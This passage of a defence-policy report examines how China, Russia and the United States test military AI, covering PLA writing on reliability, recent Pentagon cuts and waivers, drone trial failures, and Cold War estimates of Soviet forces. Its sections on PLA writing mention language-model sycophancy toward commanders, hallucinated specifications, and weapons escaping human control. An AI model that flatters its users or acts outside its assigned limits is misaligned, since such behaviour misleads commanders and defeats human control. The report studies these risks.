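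American forces have far more combat experience, but not against China. A targeting program trained on pictures from Iraq or Iran may work less well over the Taiwan Strait, where the images would differ from its training data. Recent American wars help testers learn how crews use AI under pressure, which is hard to reproduce in an exercise, but they provide much less evidence of how well the software would work against Chinese jamming and decoys.

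### Russia's tests in combat

Russia also tests weapons in formal stages. The manufacturer runs preliminary tests, a state commission oversees further trials, and the Defence Ministry then decides whether to accept the weapon. The ministry created a department for AI in 2022. How Russia tests programs that learn from data is as unclear as how China does, but more is known about Russia's practice because of its wars.

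Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said in 2021 that Russia had tested more than 320 types of weapon in Syria. One was the Uran-9, a small, remote-controlled armoured vehicle with a cannon. In 2018 a Russian military research institute reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. It also had trouble firing accurately while moving. Russia announced in early 2019 that the vehicle had entered service.

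The Uran-9 relied on human operators, so its failures provide little evidence about machine learning, but they show that Russia sent a weapon to war before fixing basic faults. Russian specialists still recorded those faults in detail and discussed them at a conference, which suggests that the military had some interest in testing.

The war in Ukraine has brought more autonomous weapons into use. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could use AI to search for and select targets. The service had examined the drone's parts, including a Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia processor. Parts can show what a drone might be able to do, but not how many trials it passed or how often it chose the wrong target. Russian videos of successful strikes are no better as evidence of reliability, because a hundred filmed hits could come from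 120 launches or from 1,000.

Russian units also use small drones from volunteer workshops, and many of these probably reach the front after little more than a flight check. Russia is thus a better example for advocates of speed of a rival that fields weapons early and improves them in battle. But Russia is at war, so every day of delay harms it. Ukraine is under the same pressure and also fields drones quickly. Neither case shows what China does in peacetime, when it cannot discover its mistakes in combat.

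### What outsiders know

| Subject | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese test rules | Regulations in force since February 2022, with test stages before and after a weapon enters service | New weapons normally pass through these stages | How often officials shorten or waive them |
| Independence of Chinese tests | One central department oversees procurement and testing; the PLA has the final say over manufacturers | Testers may feel pressure to approve weapons their superiors want | Whether a failed test has ever stopped an AI system |
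| Chinese standards for AI | Voluntary standards from a learned society in 2025 | The PLA may use them or have secret ones | What a PLA tester must check in an AI program |
| Chinese AI purchases | More than 9,000 notices from 2023–2024, many with deadlines of three to six months | The PLA is trying out many prototypes | Which products worked, and which reached units |
| Corruption | The head of the department that oversees testing lost his later post as minister, and the party expelled him for bribery | Some test or inspection results may be false | Whether anyone falsified a test of military AI |
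| Chinese accidents | Serious civilian disasters, but also a long safe period in aviation | Haste or poor oversight could affect military AI too | The PLA's own record of AI failures |
| Combat experience | No major Chinese war since 1979 | Chinese tests lack some realistic data | How well exercises make up for it |
| Russia | Trials of weapons in Syria, and drones in Ukraine that reportedly choose targets | Combat replaces some testing before fielding | Failure rates, and what trials the drones passed first |

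## What Chinese military writers say about AI reliability and control

Chinese officers and defence engineers write a great deal about what could go wrong with their own AI. Many consider unreliable AI a problem, and some think China is not yet good at testing AI. Their articles don't contain the test results that outsiders lack, but they give some idea of whether the PLA shares these concerns. Both sides of the argument could quote them, American advocates of speed to show that Chinese testing is weak and critics to show that the Chinese military is wary of AI.

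### Complaints in the defence journals

Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, is the best guide to these doubts. He searched a large database of Chinese journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He discarded the irrelevant ones, read 130 in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People at PLA units and academies wrote 20 of these, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics at other universities 12. The remaining 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

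Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they can't show how common such doubts are. He also treated some recommendations as admissions of weakness, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but it means an engineer who only asked for better test data could count as saying the existing data was poor.

Chinese military writers repeatedly cited the same obstacles: untrustworthy AI, scarce data, insecure networks, weak sensors, unreliable communications, and inadequate standards and testing. They worried that AI could not be trusted because it could not explain its recommendations, coped badly when conditions changed, and was easy to deceive. Some feared that it would hit civilians or Chinese troops, or start an unintended war.

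Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. Others worried that the PLA has too little combat data and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of a real war. Even a war might not solve the problem, because an enemy would use decoys and camouflage, and it may be impossible to confirm afterwards that an object in a picture was a tank. The writers suggested using simulated data, methods that learn from few examples, and help from commercial firms.

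The authors made some of the same points about testing as the Pentagon's guidebooks. Nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation, and trials are expensive and can be dangerous. The authors also lacked agreed standards for judging the results. They asked for standard data sets for testing AI-enabled missiles, special test sites for unmanned equipment, and trials of individual drones before whole swarms. They wrote more about how to build a test system than about the faults of the existing one. Bresnick concluded that poor standards and testing were among the most serious obstacles to the PLA's plans.

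This supports part of the case for American haste, since China may have been bad at testing AI, at least in 2022. But a military with poor test methods can hold a weapon back or field it anyway, and the articles do not show which the PLA does. The writers wanted better testing, and the voluntary standards of 2025 suggest that some of that work has begun.

More recent writings contain many of the same complaints. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Writers still complained about scarce data and officers' poor understanding of AI. Some writers had also begun to worry about hallucinations, in which a language model presents invented statements as fact, and about machine errors so unlike human ones that users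 fail to notice them.

Wang and colleagues at the think tank RAND found that Chinese writers paid little attention to escalation or uncontrolled AI. By contrast, most of the writers Bresnick cited thought that new technologies could make war between major powers more likely. Chinese writers may have lost interest in the subject, but the two studies also chose their articles differently. Bresnick searched for "strategic stability", while the RAND team focused on how the PLA hopes to use AI in attacks and logistics.

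### The commander's final say

*PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, has repeatedly stated that human commanders must make the final decisions in war. According to PTI's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield, Chinese military warns its forces*, a *PLA Daily* article on 31 December 2024 said that human control protects against the errors of a "black box", a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. It added that AI cannot take responsibility for its decisions or reflect on them as a commander can.

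The article favored an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes". Under this principle, a commander could still plan an attack, launch 100 drones and let them choose their own targets, because a human would have done the planning. The principle clearly limits software that drafts plans at headquarters, but its effect on weapons depends on what the PLA counts as execution.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted the *PLA Daily* articles that gave a human commander final authority over AI. These rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share that gave commanders final authority rose only from about 5% to 6%. Lim used keywords to count the articles, so the results show how often the newspaper repeats the principle but not whether any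 unit follows it.

### Language models and loss of control

In January 2025, *PLA Daily* published Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a full-page article on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both men were at China's National Defense University, and Hu, who had been a major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They thought that technological gaps between countries would probably bring immature AGI weapons to the battlefield, with enormous risks. They asked whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, and concluded that AI must remain under human oversight.

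They also wrote that such weapons would deter an enemy much less if they could not fire without human approval, and they urged readers to study the technology to avoid falling behind. Hegseth's strategy contains a similar conflict, but he resolved it in favour of speed. The article's English translator found no follow-up in later Chinese military writing, which turned to practical matters such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

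"Loss of control" can also mean different things. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguished a system that stops following its rules from one that people can no longer manage. A drone that attacks outside its assigned area is an example of the first. Jamming that cuts a drone off from its crew causes the second, even if the drone does exactly what its designers intended. Testing the program would help with the first problem, but the second also requires testing the radio link and what the drone does without it.

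Warnings in 2026 were about narrower faults. In June, *PLA Daily* described sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a severe threat to command decisions, according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Testers can look for it by giving a model the same intelligence twice, once from an officer who expects an attack and once from an officer who doesn't, and comparing the answers.

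The same month, engineers at the institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter warned that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar figures wrong. They did not reject the models altogether, according to MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*. These engineers have a practical reason to check the models' output, since a designer who relied on a false radar figure could build the error into an aircraft.

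### Reliability, command and the Party

Foreign accounts often merge three Chinese concerns about AI: whether it works, whether commanders control the battle, and whether the Communist Party controls the army. Software that advises the captain of a PLA destroyer when to fire on an aircraft could raise all three. It is unreliable if it mistakes an airliner for a bomber. The captain loses control if its advice comes too fast to check or without reasons. The Party loses control if the software correctly identifies an American patrol aircraft and the captain shoots it down when leaders in Beijing want to avoid a war.

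Doubts about reliability slow fielding because they lead to more trials and retraining. The PLA could also limit the software to a simpler task, such as identifying aircraft without recommending an attack.

If commanders are to keep control, designers also have to present options so that officers can judge them, and crews have to practise. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese authors have proposed standard AI courses and a library of worked examples. The PLA has a list of five things its officers often cannot do, including judging a situation and making their own operational decisions. If the list is accurate, a captain's final say is a weak protection against bad advice.

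Insisting on human control could even speed up the fielding of military AI, because an official who knows that a captain will check every recommendation may accept software that fails more often. That is reasonable only if the captain has time to check each one.

The Party's concern could delay even a weapon that had passed every test. Leaders might withhold it from distant units, or require approval from Beijing before anyone switched on its autonomous functions. There is little direct evidence that this happens. The RAND team found no PLA articles about making military AI politically reliable, and suggested that the writers may take it for granted. In *PLA Daily*, operational arguments for human command outnumbered arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one, although Lim warns that operational language can serve political purposes.

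Distrust of officers could also make leaders want AI sooner. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, suggests that leaders might turn to AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty if corruption persists among senior officers. She describes such command as a distant prospect because of political risk, bias, unreliability, and a lack of trustworthy data and skilled people. Political worries could stop the PLA from giving AI authority but encourage it to buy AI systems to monitor its officers.

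According to Lim, investigations announced in January 2026 left only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members in place. He argues that officers frightened by the purge will exaggerate how ready their units are, and that AI trained on their reports will learn from the exaggerations. The commission seems to know about the false reporting, since its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against fabricated training results.

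Ordinary testing might miss this fault. If testers hold back some of the readiness reports to check the software, those reports will contain the same exaggerations, and the software could score very well. Testers would need to inspect the units themselves. Lim points out that programs that learn from radar or camera data are less exposed. He found no *PLA Daily* article that connected political pressure to false data in military AI. The paper's writers may not have seen the connection, or may have known they couldn't publish it.

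### Enthusiasm in the same newspaper

*PLA Daily* also promotes intelligentised warfare, the PLA's term for the stage of warfare centred on AI, after mechanisation and the networking of forces. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI, including 40 on its use in decision-making. Some writers expected AI to advise commanders at first, then draft whole plans, and eventually dominate battlefield decisions.

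Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found that the newspaper's writers knew the dangers well, including biased training data, weapons that escape control, and operations too fast for political leaders to follow. They also understood that a language model can give worthless answers about military matters missing from its training data. One argument was that new forms of warfare might make such problems irrelevant, just as the motor car solved London's problem with horse manure. An official who believed this would be less willing to wait for a long trial of today's software.

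Takagi thinks the PLA is betting on AI even though it knows it may be overrating the technology. As a warning, he cites the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers, who claimed in the 1920s that bombers alone could make a country surrender. No country in the Second World War surrendered because of bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. But Takagi also recalls that German officers worked out how to use tanks while the technology was immature, and later defeated France, which had more and better tanks. A bet on immature technology can succeed, but Germany spent years developing its ideas before it depended on them in war.

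In April 2026, *PLA Daily* urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. According to Liu, its commentary said that American and Israeli operations against Iran had shown AI's practical value. Chinese writers thus cited an American system in use as a reason for China to hurry, which is the response a security dilemma would produce. Two months later, the same newspaper published the warning about sycophancy. Officials can want AI quickly and still worry about its faults, as Admiral Paparo does.

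### From writing to conduct

Some Chinese statements are meant for foreign readers. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, criticised American military AI and said that humans must stay in charge. The ministry issued his answer in Chinese and English, but only the English text says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The journal articles in the CSET study are better evidence on this point, because Chinese specialists wrote them in Chinese for each other.

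Those specialists may have other motives. An engineer who builds test data sets or simulators has a reason to say that the PLA needs more of them. The complaint may still be true, and American test offices make similar ones when they ask for money. Censorship, on the other hand, removes harsher criticism before anyone abroad can read it.

Chinese military writers may also take their concerns from foreign sources. Rong and Hu cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a wargame study they attributed to Cornell University. Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* introduces a paper by Jonathan Kwik on sycophantic military AI that came out before *PLA Daily*'s warning. A Chinese officer who repeats a foreign finding may be sincere, and Chinese language models have many of the same faults as American ones, but repeating the finding does not show that the PLA reached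 it by testing its own systems.

These writers may have no say in what the PLA buys. Many of those in Bresnick's study worked outside the PLA, and he does not claim that any of them had influence. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA had probably already bought generative AI for intelligence work. If so, published doubts did not stop the PLA from buying, though this does not prove that it ignored the warnings, because a military may buy a product to test it.

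Readers can also mistake a technical article for proof of a working capability. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper behind the report was badly written and described neither a military AI nor any experiment with Baidu's model.

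American military writing can help check how well such articles predict conduct, because outsiders know much more about the Pentagon's later actions than the PLA's. *Leadership* (Huitt, 2025), by a US Army lieutenant colonel, argued in July 2025 that AI could not replace the human factor in command decisions, much as *PLA Daily* had six months earlier. A Chinese analyst might have read the essay as a sign of American caution, but six months after it appeared, Hegseth listed testing among the blockers to rapid fielding. In April 2026, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, still warned that autonomy can erode human decision-making. Officers in both countries can publish such warnings while their leaders demand speed.

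Bresnick found that Chinese doubts about whether AI can be trusted largely matched those of the Department of Defense. Chinese authors seem more troubled by the quality of their sensors and their lack of combat data. They also cannot openly blame their leaders' politics for bad information.

Readers would learn much more about Chinese practice from an article that named a system, described how it failed a trial and reported that its designers had to fix it. Russian specialists published roughly that kind of account of the Uran-9. The RAND team found Chinese news reports of AI in logistics and training, but it found only conceptual discussion, and no published results, for AI that speeds up attack decisions or coordinates several machines.

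## What the United States has changed about testing since 2025

American changes to testing are easier to follow than Chinese practice because most of the orders are public. Since May 2025 the Department of Defense has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, let officials waive test requirements that are not set by law, and planned a drone command that will rely heavily on competitions and combat to judge its weapons. None of these orders cancels a named test, and the department does not appear to have published a list of tests it has waived. Officials mostly said they wanted to move faster and reduce waste, and they seldom cited China to justify a particular change.

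### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the military services would judge whether weapons work. The services run most of the tests. The office approves the test plans for major programmes, watches the tests and reports the results to Congress.

On 28 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 employees to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon later proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

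The staff cut left fewer people to notice that a trial was too easy or that a service had omitted bad results from its report, though it did not remove or shorten any test. Testing became less independent, and the harm is hard to measure because nobody counts the faults that a missing reviewer would have caught. Hegseth's defenders can fairly say that the services still have their own test agencies and that a second review sometimes adds only delay.

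The department also seems short of people to oversee AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The auditors found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed and that nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished.

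### Waivers and the 30-day target

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement is set by law. This is the change most likely to remove tests. Federal law requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production, and the board cannot waive that, but much AI software costs too little to count as a major programme. The test manuals and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them, although the directive's waiver clause did not cover tests.

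The strategy also requires the department to arrange with its suppliers to be able to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. This ability becomes a primary criterion in future purchases. The target does not require any unit to use a new model within 30 days, but it puts pressure on testers to finish by then.

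Thirty days is enough for some kinds of test, such as automated ones in which a computer can put thousands of stored questions to a model overnight. Tests with real users are slower. If a trained staff can work through five realistic planning problems a day, the 22 working days in that period yield 110 trials. Even if the model makes no serious mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate is almost 3%. Testers could get more time if the supplier gave them the model before its public release, or if units used it only for minor tasks while testing continued.

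Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office oversees the effort, defended the strategy by saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. There is also a practical reason for the target, since long tests make little sense for models that suppliers soon replace.

Kane and Chaudhry argued in August 2026 that the department had set the target without working out how to meet it safely. On 1 May it had increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but they saw no matching increase in test facilities, staff or lawyers. If each company released four models a year, testers would have 32 to examine, and at 30 days each they would usually be testing two or three at once. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual did not cover these models.

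Kane and Chaudhry also cited HalluLens, a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those results date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The range is still a reason to test a model on the task it will perform, since a good score on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

The department missed its July deadline for the AI demonstrations, which, according to Kane and Chaudhry, should have shown small teams competing and quickly improving their systems in conditions close to real operations. By mid-August the department had said nothing about the projects' status, so outsiders cannot tell whether testing delayed them or whether the board had waived any of their tests.

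### The June memorandum

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to eliminate unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also adds to testing by defining robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is demanding if testers enforce it, because a drone trained in the desert would also have to cope with snow.

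Officials had 90 days to plan more computing facilities, including a test range for AI, and 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. The range depends on Congress funding it, and the methods may stay secret. Neither order removes or shortens a test, and a new range could reduce the queues that delay programmes. By early December the administration did not appear to have announced the range or published the methods.

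Kane and Chaudhry criticised the memorandum for not directing any funding to assurance and not identifying the office responsible for it. The funding criticism is fair, but the other is only partly right, because the memorandum assigns the drafting of test methods to the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. They also attributed to the memorandum a requirement that agencies deploy new models within a month. That deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

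Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz were more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He added that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying compliance with it. Horowitz, who oversaw autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, but doubted whether people would trust the Trump administration to carry it out.

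*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a later instruction that encourages programmers to use AI but keeps checks in place. Under the instruction, which took effect on 8 September, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. All AI-written code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand. Before deploying an AI system, officials must verify that it meets its performance benchmarks, and they must keep monitoring it in use. The instruction could save time in writing software without shortening the tests. But it is also department policy, so the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of it.

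### The overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive on autonomous weapons. By early December the department had not announced a new version, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force, and nobody outside the government can say what the update will change.

The rewrite of the directive could be modest. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the last update left the core of the policy unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised that version for changing too little and for still allowing waivers of senior review. A new version could simplify those reviews to speed up approvals, or it could weaken the requirement for rigorous, realistic testing, which would matter much more.

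NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's text is less strict and allows approved weapons to choose their own targets. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had asked Hegseth what the department was considering but had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

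Competition was part of the argument for this change. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any discussion of the policy must include what adversaries are doing, because American forces will have to respond to their new capabilities. Michael had told senators much the same in May, and neither claimed that adversaries test their weapons less.

### Project Agincourt

In July 2026, Hegseth created a central office for drones and other unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, through which the office is to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent reports that a memorandum of 30 November gave the command until 1 October 2027 to reach initial capability (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memorandum, Hegseth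 could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the legislation the command needs.

Hegseth said the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it, and he pointed to cheap computing, advanced AI and commercial manufacturing. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, discusses Ukraine and mentions US-Chinese disputes over AI, but it does not quote Hegseth citing China, or Chinese testing, as the reason for the command.

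The project does part of its testing after systems enter service. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that they would not declare systems ready "on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. A unit can meet this high standard only after it receives the system. MeriTalk notes that the letter did not say when operational testing would begin.

Testing may also become less independent. According to the National Law Review, the drone office will handle developmental testing, and a task force for autonomous warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Officers responsible for getting drones to units will therefore also judge whether the drones are ready. They will know the users' needs better than an outside tester would, but they will have a reason to overlook faults that would delay delivery.

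ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the DRPM-UxS office delivered more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East in 2026. The report does not describe the tests these systems passed, and many of them may contain little AI. The office plans to supply the forces facing China next.

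Competitions can replace some paperwork and produce useful evidence. In September the start-up Vector came fourth among long-range strike drones in a Pentagon contest, which earned it an order for 5,000 drones, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. But contests select the highest scorers, and high scores are partly luck. Suppose 20 companies each fly ten missions, and every drone has a true success rate of 80%. Each drone has about an 11% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets one is about 90%. The buyer would then see no failures from a drone that fails one mission in five on average. Flying the winners again before placing a large order would give a more accurate estimate of their success rates.

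### Failed trials in 2025

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a series of failures involving Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons and the software that controls them. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen unmanned boats running Anduril's software stopped working and sat in the water, where other vessels could have hit them. Sailors warned afterwards that such failures could kill people. The newspaper also reported engine damage to the company's unmanned fighter in a ground test and a 22-acre fire in Oregon after a trial of its counter-drone system.

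Anduril replied that such failures are normal in weapons development and did not reveal fundamental flaws, and that it improves its products by testing constantly and failing often. This is a reasonable defense of the trials. The exercise revealed a fault before the boats were needed in combat, and a boat that stops when its software has a problem is safer than one that steers at random. But Anduril's method depends on many trials, so it is a poor argument for holding fewer.

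A failed trial makes a weapon safer only if someone records the failure, the company repairs the fault, and the Navy repeats the exercise. The public learned of these failures from the *Journal*, whose account does not show whether the boats later passed the same trial. The *Journal* also reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. In that case, soldiers discovered the problem in combat.

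In another accident that summer, an unmanned boat stalled during a Navy test off California, and another company's boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported in August 2025. Testing either boat alone might not have revealed how it would behave around the other, which is a reason to keep large exercises even when each product has passed its own tests.

### Congress and the test requirements

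In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, set criteria for testing them, and create a repository for failures and near misses. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive these requirements because they would be law. The bill would also require the operational test office to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", which ordinary trials leave out.

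Liang reports that the committee's text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The text also gives the test office more work, while the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Another section of the bill would create a robotics command with its own authority over operational testing, which could put the tester and the user in the same organisation.

The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Leaders of the two committees were still negotiating a final bill in late November. Even if they drop the Senate's test provisions, the subject is likely to return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January. Reed co-wrote the bill on which most of those provisions are based.

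### Has China responded?

No known public Chinese order or article names one of the changes in American testing and calls for faster fielding or lighter tests. Such a document would be the best evidence that the changes had made China hurry, but its absence is only weak evidence that China has ignored them, since the PLA could discuss American testing in secret. The large RAND study of Chinese military writing also stops in July 2025, two months after the cut to the test office and before all the changes of 2026.

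Some of what looks like China's response to Hegseth's actions from May 2025 onwards came before them. The PLA's AI procurement notices with short deadlines date from 2023 and 2024. China's revised rules on equipment research took effect in March 2025, and its 2027 goal for Taiwan is older still. These may, however, be reactions to earlier American programmes.

The closest thing to a Chinese response is an April 2026 commentary in *PLA Daily* that urged faster adoption of AI. It appeared three months after Hegseth's strategy, but it cited the war with Iran rather than American test rules. *PLA Daily* might have published the same commentary even if every system used in that war had passed a full set of trials.

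A cut in American testing could also give Chinese planners less reason to rush their own AI into service and more reason to invest in decoys, if they expect American AI to be less reliable or easier to fool as a result. But they may not know which American systems went untested. A public record of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers would help Congress judge the policy, but it would also show Chinese engineers where to look for weaknesses.

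## How well rivals' weapons were estimated in the past

During the Cold War, American officials made decisions about weapons using forecasts of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies. Many of these estimates are now public and can be compared with what the Soviet Union built. Forecasts of long-range bombers and missiles were far too high in the late 1950s, and forecasts of missiles were far too low in the 1960s.

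### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet Union appeared to have at least 20 Bisons, jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. Analysts assumed that others were under repair and estimated that the Soviet Union might have up to 40. The CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the pilots had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past in different formations. Those ten were probably all that existed. Arms Control Wonk (2012) instead describes ten bombers of two types making six passes, but in both accounts observers counted aircraft more than once.

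A second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear, appeared that July. In 1954 the agencies had forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they thought the Soviets had only about 75 heavy bombers, but they forecast 700 by mid-1959, 400 Bisons and 300 Bears. They admitted they lacked the intelligence to be confident about the planned size of the force. They relied heavily on a judgement that Soviet leaders would want many bombers to attack American nuclear forces.

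The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. According to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, they photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons. But this did not prove that Soviet factories had stopped building bombers, and in January 1957 US intelligence agencies raised their forecast to 800 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1960.

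The Army's intelligence chief dissented from the projection of 500 Bison bombers by mid-1960. He noted that the Soviets had 40 in October 1956 and were building two or three a month, but would need to build more than ten a month to reach 500. At three a month, they would have only about 175. He proposed a range of 180 to 500.

The bomber forecast also inflated the forecast for tankers, the aircraft that refuel bombers in flight. The agencies calculated that 500 Bisons would need about 350 tankers, and they expected the Soviets to be building towards that number, although they knew of no tanker in production or in service.

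U-2 photographs of aircraft factories eventually led US intelligence agencies to lower their estimates of Soviet bombers. By 1958 they put the heavy force at 100 to 125 aircraft, including tankers. Former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of an official history, that the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 more fitted out as tankers.

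But the agencies underestimated the number of Soviet medium bombers, which could reach Europe and Asia but not return from most American targets. They expected the Soviets to stop at about 700, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Garthoff attributes the error to American estimators' assumption that Soviet planners, like them, cared most about attacks on the United States.

### The missile gap

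In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In December 1957 their new estimate was 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), Stoertz, one of the estimators, recalled giving the earliest possible dates for arbitrary totals such as 100 and 500 missiles. Such early figures showed how soon the Soviets could have that many missiles and were not predictions that they would.

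In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by the following July, but by late August 1959 it knew of only 15. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), reports that the panel concluded the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace and had no crash programme. US intelligence agencies accepted this but still forecast hundreds of missiles. In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), they described their judgement of how many ICBMs the Soviets wanted as the estimate's critical feature, and they based that judgement partly on calculation.

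The table shows how many launchers US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have in mid-1963. The agencies could not agree on a figure in August 1960, so the main forecast for that month is the CIA director's.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | No separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
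| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | No separate figure |

The Soviets had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963. US intelligence forecasts for earlier dates were less accurate. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but they had four.

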